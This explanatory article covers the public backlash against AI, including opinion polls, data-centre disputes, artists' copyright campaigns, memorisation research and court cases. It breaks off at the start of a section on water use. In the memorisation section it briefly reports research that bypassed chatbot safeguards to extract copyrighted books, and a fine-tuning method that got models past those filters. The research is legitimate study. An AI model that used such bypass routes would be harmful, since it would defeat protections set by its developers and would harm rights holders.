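# The public backlash against AI, and whether indiscriminate criticism makes the industry's reputation harder to repair

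## What are people angry about, and how widespread is the anger?

The backlash against AI is the public opposition, organised and unorganised, to artificial intelligence, the companies that make it and the data centres that run it. It began in earnest in late 2022, when programs that write and draw on request first reached a mass audience. By the end of 2026 it included illustrators, nurses, homeowners, students, environmental groups and a fair number of people who use AI every day. Their complaints often have little in common except their target. A novelist who objects to AI companies copying her books and a farmer who objects to a new power line rely on different facts, and one may be right while the other is mistaken.

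### How companies make and run a model

Many of the complaints are about a particular step in making AI. Most of the dispute concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of human work. The core of such a system is a model, which consists of a very long list of numerical settings, often hundreds of billions of them, and a procedure for turning an input into an output.

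Training means adjusting those settings. For a text model, a program takes a passage somebody wrote, hides the next word, and has the model compute a probability for every word that might come next. The program then shifts each setting slightly to make the word the writer used more probable. Engineers repeat this over trillions of words. For many image models, the program adds random speckle to a picture and adjusts the settings until the model can remove it. Both procedures need existing text or pictures, and companies gathered most of these from the web, books and image collections, generally without asking the people who made them. Paid workers later write sample answers and grade the system's replies.

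Inference is running a trained model to answer a user's prompt. A text model produces its reply one word or part of a word at a time, and each requires a new round of computation. A company pays for a model's main training run once but pays for inference on every prompt, so its inference costs rise as the product becomes more popular.

Both kinds of work happen in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. The chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, and they fail if it builds up. Operators remove the heat with fans, chilled liquid or evaporating water. Evaporation tends to use less electricity but more water than mechanical chillers, so keeping a promise to use less of one can mean using more of the other.

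### From the artists' protests to the ballot

In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, artists covered the front page of ArtStation, a portfolio site for illustrators, with placards against AI-generated images. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, recalls two labour disputes that followed, the Hollywood strikes of 2023 and a 2024 protest by Californian nurses against "untested" AI in hospitals. The writers and actors in Hollywood were striking over pay from streaming as well as the fear of being replaced by AI, which is the only cause Angelo gives.

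From 2025, much of the conflict shifted to where data centres are built. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects the main episodes. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against a data-centre campus linked to Amazon, where the central concern was water use in the desert. A month later Prince George's County in Maryland suspended all data-centre development after a resident's petition drew over 20,000 signatures in two weeks. In December more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, or temporary ban, on building data centres, and by February 2026 legislators in at least 14 states had introduced moratorium bills. That spring students booed commencement speakers who talked about AI, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures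 about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them.

### The grievances

Artists, writers and musicians object that companies trained models on their work without permission or payment and now sell a product that competes with them. People who live near data centres object to the amount of water used for cooling, and households object to higher power bills, which they believe the data centres cause. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use.

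People fear that AI will do their work more cheaply than they can. In the same poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, though only 30% of people in work were concerned about their own job. People also complain about "slop", the mass of low-quality machine-made text and video they must now sort through. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 72% were concerned about AI filling the internet with fake material. The gravest accusations about harm to children come from parents who have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in a chatbot. A milder and much more common worry is about schooling, with 64% of Quinnipiac's respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in education.

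Another complaint is that a few companies and their owners will get the gains from AI while everyone else bears the burdens. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see that risk (66% to 36%), but answers varied little by income. Opinion on military use depends on the task. Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed letting AI select targets, by 51% to 36%, but were evenly divided on using it for surveillance.

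The last concern is catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI systems escape human control or help somebody kill on a vast scale. How many people report this fear depends heavily on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, 33% of people in an Ipsos poll rated the risk of human extinction as high. These figures are compatible because people can worry about something they think is unlikely, but quoting only the 73% makes the fear look firmer than it is.

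### Is concern still rising?

The longest consistent record comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published in August 2026, gives the newest reading, from a June survey of 3,488 adults. The table shows percentages for all US adults and for two age groups.

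| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. That share rose to 52% over the next eight months and has since stayed between 50% and 52%, which is no movement given the latest survey's margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the question's wording changed after 2021, but the change came before the December 2022 survey and so cannot explain the jump. These results don't quite support either the writers who say concern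 has been flat since ChatGPT or those who say it is still climbing, such as Alberto, who writes that American pessimism about AI "has not reversed or plateaued".

Concern among adults as a whole rose steeply once and then levelled off. Among adults under 30 it kept rising, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that age group. Concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% in 2023 to 47%, though this has received much less attention. The two changes offset each other, so the overall figure stayed flat.

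Other pollsters do report a recent rise, though a smaller one than the headlines suggest. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In net terms, seven of those eleven points came from people with no opinion and four from people who had expected more good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% who said so in 2023. Adults under 30 are again the exception, with the share rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

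### Dislike, concern and anger

Roser compared five recent American surveys, all based on random samples, and found that the wording of the questions mattered a good deal. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it, and only 9% chose the positive answer in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. When there is no middle answer, the positive share is far larger. In Ipsos's October 2026 survey, 42% said AI was good for society and 57% said it was bad. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

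Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, is the exception among recent American polls. It found views of AI to be 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in the first days of October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Such a large change in a month is a reason not to rely on either result. The even split may also reflect the question, since Navigator asked how people felt about AI in general rather than how they thought it affected society. Ipsos's respondents thought AI was bad for society by a 15-point margin, but split 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

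Headlines about hatred of AI exaggerate the poll results. Angelo's article relies on an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, in which 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. That net score of minus 20 was worse than the score for ICE, the federal immigration police. But 27% were neutral about AI, and 22% felt "very negative" about it, compared with 47% for ICE. Most of the politicians on the list also had a larger share of "very negative" ratings than AI did. Responses were more negative on a second question, in which 57% said AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

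Pollsters seldom ask specifically about anger, but Gallup did in *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. Thirty-one per cent agreed that AI makes them angry, up nine points in a year. Over the same period, excitement fell 14 points to 22% and hope fell nine points to 18%. Curiosity was still the most common feeling, at 49%. Anger was far more common among those who never use AI (59%) than among daily users (18%). Daily users have not grown angrier, but their excitement has dropped by 18 points.

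Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In February 2026, Pew found that 63% said it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said "too fast" in an October AP-NORC poll. Few of these people seem to want an end to AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents preferred slowing development to stopping it.

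### Outside the United States

American attitudes toward AI differ from those in most of the world. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that worry is high in Western countries. Britain is one example. In *The British reserve* (2026), Ipsos found that 62% of Britons are nervous about products that use AI and 29% are excited, compared with averages of 50% and 51% across 32 countries.

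Optimism about AI abroad does not extend to work. Pew surveyed over 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both jobs and inequality. Optimism may also be cooling. The worldwide share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, but a year later Ipsos (2026) found that share lower in 17 of the 28 countries it had surveyed both times.

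### More use, less favour

Americans are using AI more while growing more negative about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question slightly in between. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

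A person can find a chatbot useful at work, feel she has little choice about using it, and still think the country would be better off with less of it. Chatbot users mostly find the tools useful. Among all adults, 30% said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% said that they hurt it. This is bad news for the many AI companies that hoped people would like AI more as they got used to it. Frequent users do view AI more favorably than non-users, but that may be because people who like AI use it more, and even daily users are becoming less positive about it among the young.

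### Three reputations

These polls separately measure three things that are easily confused: the reputations of AI itself, the AI industry, and individual AI companies. AI's reputation is what people expect it to do to them and to society. The industry's reputation is what the public expects of AI companies as a group, and an individual company's reputation may be better or worse than the group's.

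Opinion of AI and trust in the companies developing and using it need not move together. Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures for the technology shifted between 2024 and 2026, but in Pew's surveys the share of Americans with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%. Over the same period, Republican distrust fell from 60% to 53% and Democratic distrust rose from 59% to 65%. Both parties were judging the same companies, so something other than the companies' conduct, most likely the change of president, must account for part of the gap. Many people also have little basis for judging individual companies. Navigator Research found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic. People may know a product without knowing who runs the firm, but a public this unfamiliar with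 the people in charge will probably find it hard to tell a careful company from a careless one.

That difficulty matters because the complaints vary so much in quality. Some are well-founded objections, whose facts hold up when checked and whose harms are large enough to matter. Others are indiscriminate criticism, in which people blame AI for every harm alike, regardless of evidence or scale. Indiscriminate criticism might make the AI industry's bad reputation harder to repair. People who hear a false claim about water might discount a true one about power bills, and a company that spends money to fix a real fault but still faces the same accusations might not bother next time. But loud, careless criticism may also be what gets companies to fix anything at all.

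## How well founded is the artists' complaint?

Illustrators were among the first to organise against generative AI, and they usually call it theft. People use that word to make at least four different claims: that companies took artists' work without consent, that AI models store copies of the work and paste pieces of it together, that the training broke the law, and that artists are losing income because of it. Any of these could be true while the rest are false.

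### The campaigns

The ArtStation protest of December 2022 had no leader or list of signatures. After machine-made pictures began to appear on the site's front page, artists posted a crossed-out "AI" that, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* (2022), came from the artist Alexander Nanitchkov. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reports that users uploaded a protest image thousands of times within a week. They wanted the site to remove AI content. Epic Games, which owns ArtStation, replied that its guidelines did not prohibit AI tools. The site's managers refused a ban but promised tags that would let artists allow or forbid training on their pictures. Basic Income Today's *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation* notes that the protest could not immediately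 affect Stable Diffusion, the best-known free image generator, because its makers had finished training it long before.

The largest petition, the one-sentence Statement on AI Training, came out in October 2024. Ed Newton-Rex wrote it. He is a composer who had resigned from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, over its use of unlicensed work. The statement calls the unlicensed use of creative works for training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and says it must not be permitted. Over 25,000 people had signed when Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* appeared, and Publishers Weekly later put the number at nearly 50,000. The Art Newspaper (2024) lists the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the actor Julianne Moore and all five members of Radiohead among the signatories. The statement is narrower than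 the ArtStation protest because it objects to unlicensed training, not to AI pictures as such, and makes no claim about how the models work.

In Britain the campaigns of 2025 targeted a government proposal to let companies train AI on any work whose owner had not opted out. On 25 February, the last day of the public consultation, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released a silent album that Newton-Rex had organised. Its twelve track titles spell out "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". Newspapers ran matching "Make It Fair" covers the same day. Baroness Kidron, a film director in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would have forced companies to disclose the works they used, and in May over 400 artists, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter supporting it. The Lords voted for disclosure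 several times, but the Commons removed it. Of those who answered the consultation online, 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case and 3% chose the government's option. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures reflect how well the artists mobilised more than what the country thought.

In January 2026 about 800 artists, writers and actors, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, joined "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a US campaign run by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-industry groups. In March campaigners at the London Book Fair gave away *Don't Steal This Book*, which contains only the names of some 10,000 authors who supported it. Later that month the British government said it no longer had a preferred option. That is the clearest concession any of these campaigns has won, though ministers have not adopted the artists' position. In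 *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) reports growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia and counts eight new AI copyright suits in the United States that month.

### Did companies take the work without consent?

The artists are right that their work was used without their consent, and the companies hardly dispute it. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on subsets of LAION-5B, a list of web addresses and captions for 5.85 billion pictures. A German non-profit had compiled the list by running software over a public archive of the web, and nobody contacted the people who had made the pictures. David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, told *Forbes* in September 2022 that his company had not sought consent from living artists either, because it had no practical way to find out where a hundred million images came from.

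More detail about Midjourney may come out in court, where Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the company. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved a protocol requiring Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

One exception is Adobe, which says it trained its Firefly generator on its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and work whose copyright has expired. Some contributors to that library complain that they agreed to its terms before such a product existed. Some other companies let artists opt out, but an artist must first discover that a company has her pictures, and opting out doesn't change a model that has already finished training.

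Training on artists' work without their consent is not necessarily wrong. Reviewers quote novels without asking, and search engines copy web pages to index them, but few authors call either theft. Whether training resembles those uses depends partly on what a model keeps of the work.

### Why "collage" is the wrong word

When three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the portfolio site DeviantArt in January 2023, their lawyers called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool". Unlike a collage maker, an image generator does not keep a stock of pictures, pick some, cut them up or stick the pieces together.

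Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, the kind that engineers train to remove random speckle, or noise, from pictures. The program first compresses a training picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid with one forty-eighth as many numbers. Call that grid *x*₀. It then picks a noise level *t* at random, draws a grid of random numbers *ε*, and mixes the two:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

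The value of *a*ₜ lies between 1, which leaves the picture clean, and 0, which leaves only noise. The model receives the mixture *x*ₜ, the noise level and the picture's caption, and estimates the noise *ε*. The program measures the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, adjusts the model's settings slightly to reduce that difference, and moves on to the next picture. After billions of steps, the settings capture statistical patterns in which shapes, colours and textures go with which words.

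To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and a prompt. The model estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and these two steps repeat a few dozen times until a picture remains. The program has no training pictures to consult during this process.

Stable Diffusion is too small to hold copies of most of the pictures used to train it. The first public versions took up about 4 gigabytes, and Stability AI trained them using a collection of about 2.3 billion pictures. That comes to less than two bytes per picture, while a single uncompressed colour pixel takes three.

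Still, the collage idea has some basis. For any finite set of training pictures, one can write down the function that guesses the noise best, and a generator that used it would only reproduce its training pictures. Diffusion models make new pictures because they fall short of this ideal. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains one way this happens. For small networks in which each part of the picture depends only on its near surroundings, Kamb and Ganguli could closely predict each output by treating it as a mosaic of small patches from different training images. The networks did not store these patches, and the theory is less accurate for networks that can relate distant parts of a picture to each other, as commercial generators do. But the result is a reason to doubt the opposite claim, that a model learns only abstract concepts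 and keeps nothing specific from its training pictures.

### How often models reproduce what they trained on

The two-bytes argument relies on an average, so it is weak evidence about pictures that appear in the training data hundreds of times. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues (2023) selected the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. A model that has memorised a picture tends to produce the same image whatever noise it starts from, so they searched for captions whose outputs were nearly identical and compared those outputs with the originals. They recovered 94 training pictures by a strict pixel-by-pixel standard, and checking by eye raised the count to 109.

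That is about one in 3,700 of the pictures most likely to be memorised, and most of those recovered appeared in the training set at least 100 times. The rate for an ordinary illustrator's portfolio should be much lower. But rare pictures can sometimes be recovered too. The same team tried to extract 500 highly unusual images from Imagen, a Google model, and recovered three, but the method recovered none from Stable Diffusion.

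A looser standard, which counts a copied object or background as well as a copied picture, gives a higher rate. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2023), Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion several thousand captions from its training data and compared the results with 12 million of the training pictures. They found that about 1.9% of the outputs closely resembled one of those pictures. They searched less than 1% of the training set, so they must have missed some matches, but using training captions also made matches more likely than ordinary prompts would.

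Neither method is designed to detect copyrighted characters. Copyright protects a character such as Mario in any pose, so a new drawing of him can infringe without matching any picture in the training set. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that Midjourney would produce close likenesses of film stills from prompts as vague as "popular movie screencap". They were looking for examples, so they did not measure how often this happens. Copyright in characters helps Nintendo and Disney much more than it helps a freelance illustrator without famous characters.

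Text models memorise more than image models do, at least of famous books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) split books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The test is demanding, because to have an even chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right, a model must give each correct token a probability of nearly 99% on average.

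The filters meant to stop commercial chatbots from producing this kind of output can fail, though for a time many people assumed they worked. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026) tested four chatbots by giving each the opening words of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. After bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. They recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Newer models have since replaced all four. Liu and colleagues (2026) found another way past the filters in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They gave chatbots extra training on a harmless-looking task, expanding plot summaries into prose, and the models then reproduced up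 to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the extra training data.

Models contain copies of some works, in the sense that a determined user can extract them. Most of these works are very famous or duplicated very often, and the work of the artists who complain most is seldom either.

### Was the training unlawful?

In the United States, the answer depends on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, especially whether it transforms the original into something new; the nature of the original work; how much the user copied; and the effect on the market for the original. The table shows where the main cases stood in December 2026.

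| Case | Court | Material | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen v. Stability AI | Federal, California | Artists' pictures | Key hearing in September 2027 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Federal, California | Books | Training fair, pirated library not; settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Federal, California | Books | Meta won on training |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Federal appeals, Philadelphia | Legal summaries | Use not fair |
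| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London | Photographs | Stability won on copyright; Getty appealed |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Regional court, Munich | Song lyrics | OpenAI lost at first instance |

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But the company had earlier downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that later fair uses did not excuse this.

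The piracy finding exposed Anthropic to large damages under American copyright law. An owner who registered a book in time can claim between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proving any loss, and Alsup let the owners sue together as a class. For the roughly 482,000 books the settlement covers, the minimum would have cost Anthropic about $360 million and the maximum over $72 billion. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, when authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic paid for the way it obtained the books, after winning on the training itself, and a settlement sets no precedent. The settlement therefore doesn't prove that AI training is illegal,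 though people often cite it as proof.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, decided for Meta against Kadrey and twelve other authors, but in terms that encouraged other authors to sue. He thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He was most concerned that a model could flood the market with competing works, even if none of them copied anything. The authors lost because they had barely argued this and had offered no useful evidence for it. Their own experts had not got Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books, which is consistent with the tiny share of *Sandman Slim* that Cooper and colleagues later measured. Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had passed on pirated copies while downloading them.

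The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with a copyright owner. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival search engine. Its contractor used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with better and worse passages from judgments. On 29 September 2026 a panel in Philadelphia held that this was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the matter "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company had copied to compete directly and for a very similar purpose.

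The court also notes that Ross's system was not generative. Commentators disagree about the ruling. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, states his view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The most useful part of the ruling for artists may be that Ross lost even though its search engine never showed users the headnotes it had copied, only text from judgments, which nobody owns. Artists may therefore be able to win without proving that an image generator stores or reproduces their pictures. But makers of image generators can argue that their programs create new pictures, whereas Ross only pointed people to existing text. The ruling does not bind the courts in California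 and New York that are hearing the largest cases.

The artists' own suit, Andersen v. Stability AI, is the oldest of the cases against makers of image generators, and it is years from ending. Judge William Orrick threw out most of it in 2023 but allowed an amended version to go ahead in August 2024. The suit now includes a fourth defendant, the AI company Runway. The hearing on fair use and on whether the artists may sue as a class is set for 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026), and the judge has not set a trial date. The artists asked for the latest delay, and Stability AI opposed it.

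Decisions may come sooner in New York, where authors and newspapers are opposing OpenAI's motions for judgment without a trial. In a supporting brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that companies already buy licences for AI training, so unlicensed training deprives owners of sales, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. In a case that music publishers brought over song lyrics, a California judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. But a judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had stripped ownership details from art it used for training. The artist may try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

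European courts have dealt more directly with what a model contains. Getty Images, the photo agency, dropped its main claim against Stability AI during the London trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an illegal copy brought into the country. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model does not store the photographs, though she found a few trade mark infringements where early versions had reproduced Getty's watermark. Getty took the copyright point to the Court of Appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* is accurately titled, because Getty abandoned the question of whether training in Britain needs a licence and cannot revive it on appeal.

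A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich ruled that a model can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would output the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The judges held that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters, that this counted as reproduction, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The two rulings conflict less than the headlines implied, because GEMA proved that particular works had been memorised, while Getty's case did not depend on any memorised photograph. The photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued over the use of his picture in compiling the LAION collection, lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025.

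Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court believes Google could be responsible when answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright. The court often follows its advisers but does not have to.

### Are artists losing income?

The best evidence comes from websites where clients hire freelancers by the job, because researchers can follow the same kinds of work before and after a new AI product appears. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to AI with others whose work AI could not easily do. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and similar workers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. Freelancers who sold images suffered similar losses after the main image generators came out. Experienced and highly rated freelancers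 did no better than the rest, which goes against the common reassurance that AI replaces only mediocre work.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied demand for freelance work in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, using more than a million job posts on a large freelancing site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell 17% after the image generators arrived. Earnings may not have fallen by as much as advertised jobs, since some clients may have hired people they already knew. But with the same number of illustrators competing for fewer posts, their incomes probably fell.

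In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam studied an online image marketplace that had begun to accept AI-made pictures. Far more images went on sale and buyers bought more of them, but artists who did not use AI fared worse. Writers may face something similar. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked graduates of leading writing programmes and several chatbots to imitate 50 well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions at first. When the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, the experts preferred the machine's versions. This result is close to the evidence that Chhabria found missing in Kadrey's case, although the study measured preferences for short excerpts rather than sales.

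Surveys of artists report larger harm but are weaker evidence. In a January 2024 survey of about 800 members of the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of the illustrators and 36% of the translators said they had already lost work to AI. In a University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists in 2025, 39% said their income had suffered. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such surveys, and artists who stop getting commissions can rarely be sure why. Forecasts need even more caution. A study for CISAC, the international confederation of royalty collectors, predicts that musicians will have 24% of their income at risk by 2028, but this figure depends on assumptions about how much AI-generated music people will listen to.

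Salaried workers seem to have fared better. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their official pay records. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours up to 2024 in eleven occupations exposed to AI, which included journalism and marketing but not illustration. Employers are slow to cut wages or dismiss people, but many artists are freelancers, whose clients can simply not post the next job.

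None of these studies can measure how much of the loss comes from *unlicensed* training. A generator trained only on licensed pictures would still produce a book cover in seconds, and publishers would be just as tempted to use it. Licensing would bring artists a fee and might make generators more expensive or worse, but it would not bring back the commissions. A copyright ruling could therefore satisfy artists who want compensation, but not those who want their old market back.

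### The case for unlicensed training

Companies argue that a model learns from pictures much as an art student does, and that nobody has ever needed a licence to learn. Judge Alsup agreed, saying the authors' complaint was like objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Judge Chhabria called this comparison inapt because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. Artists add that the student buys the book or visits the gallery, and that engineers copy each file before training begins.

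The comparison is stronger for style. Copyright has never protected a manner of drawing, and illustrators depend on the freedom to borrow styles as much as anyone. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter, found in 2022 that users had put his name into tens of thousands of prompts for AI image generators. He understandably objected, but a law that let him stop machines from imitating his style could also let a studio stop illustrators from imitating the studio's style.

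In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) argue that requiring developers to get permission is impractical when the works in a training set have millions of owners. No developer could find them all, so the works would go unused and nobody would get paid. If only the richest companies could afford licences, students, academics and small firms would lose access to the technology, and the big AI companies would face less competition.

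Artists reply that companies do buy licences when they have to. In 2024, for example, HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 a title, half of it to the author. It is also possible to train models without unlicensed work. In 2025 researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained models on it that roughly matched Meta's small Llama models of 2023. A useful model therefore does not need unlicensed novels, though these models were well behind the best of their day.

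The companies probably overstate the cost of paying for pictures, and the artists probably overestimate what they would receive. At one dollar each, 2.3 billion pictures would cost $2.3 billion, which is a large sum but not much more than Anthropic agreed to pay for its pirated library. An illustrator with 500 pictures in the set would get a single payment of $500, and no likely rate would make up for a lost career. A collecting society, like those that pay songwriters for radio play, could handle the payments without first tracing every owner.

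### Which claims hold

The artists are right about consent. Companies trained the leading image generators on billions of pictures without asking the people who made them, and they defend the practice rather than deny it.

The claim that models paste stored pictures together is wrong about how they work. A weaker version is true, because models can reproduce large parts of some famous books and a small number of images that are heavily duplicated in their training data. An ordinary illustrator's pictures are probably not among those images.

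Courts have not settled whether the training was unlawful. American judges have ruled against pirated libraries and against a company that copied to build a direct competitor. But no American appeals court has ruled on a generative system, and no court has decided whether training an image generator on artists' pictures is fair use.

The claim that AI has reduced artists' income holds for freelancers in the kinds of work most exposed to it, where several studies with good comparison groups found losses. It is unproven for artists in general, and researchers have not yet determined how much of the harm came from unlicensed training and how much a fully licensed competitor would have caused anyway.

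## How much water does AI use?

Published estimates of the water used for one chatbot reply range from about a quarter of a millilitre to just over half a litre, roughly a two-thousandfold difference. The estimates differ in which water they include, which models they cover and when they were made. The highest also relies on an assumption about electricity that was almost certainly wrong.
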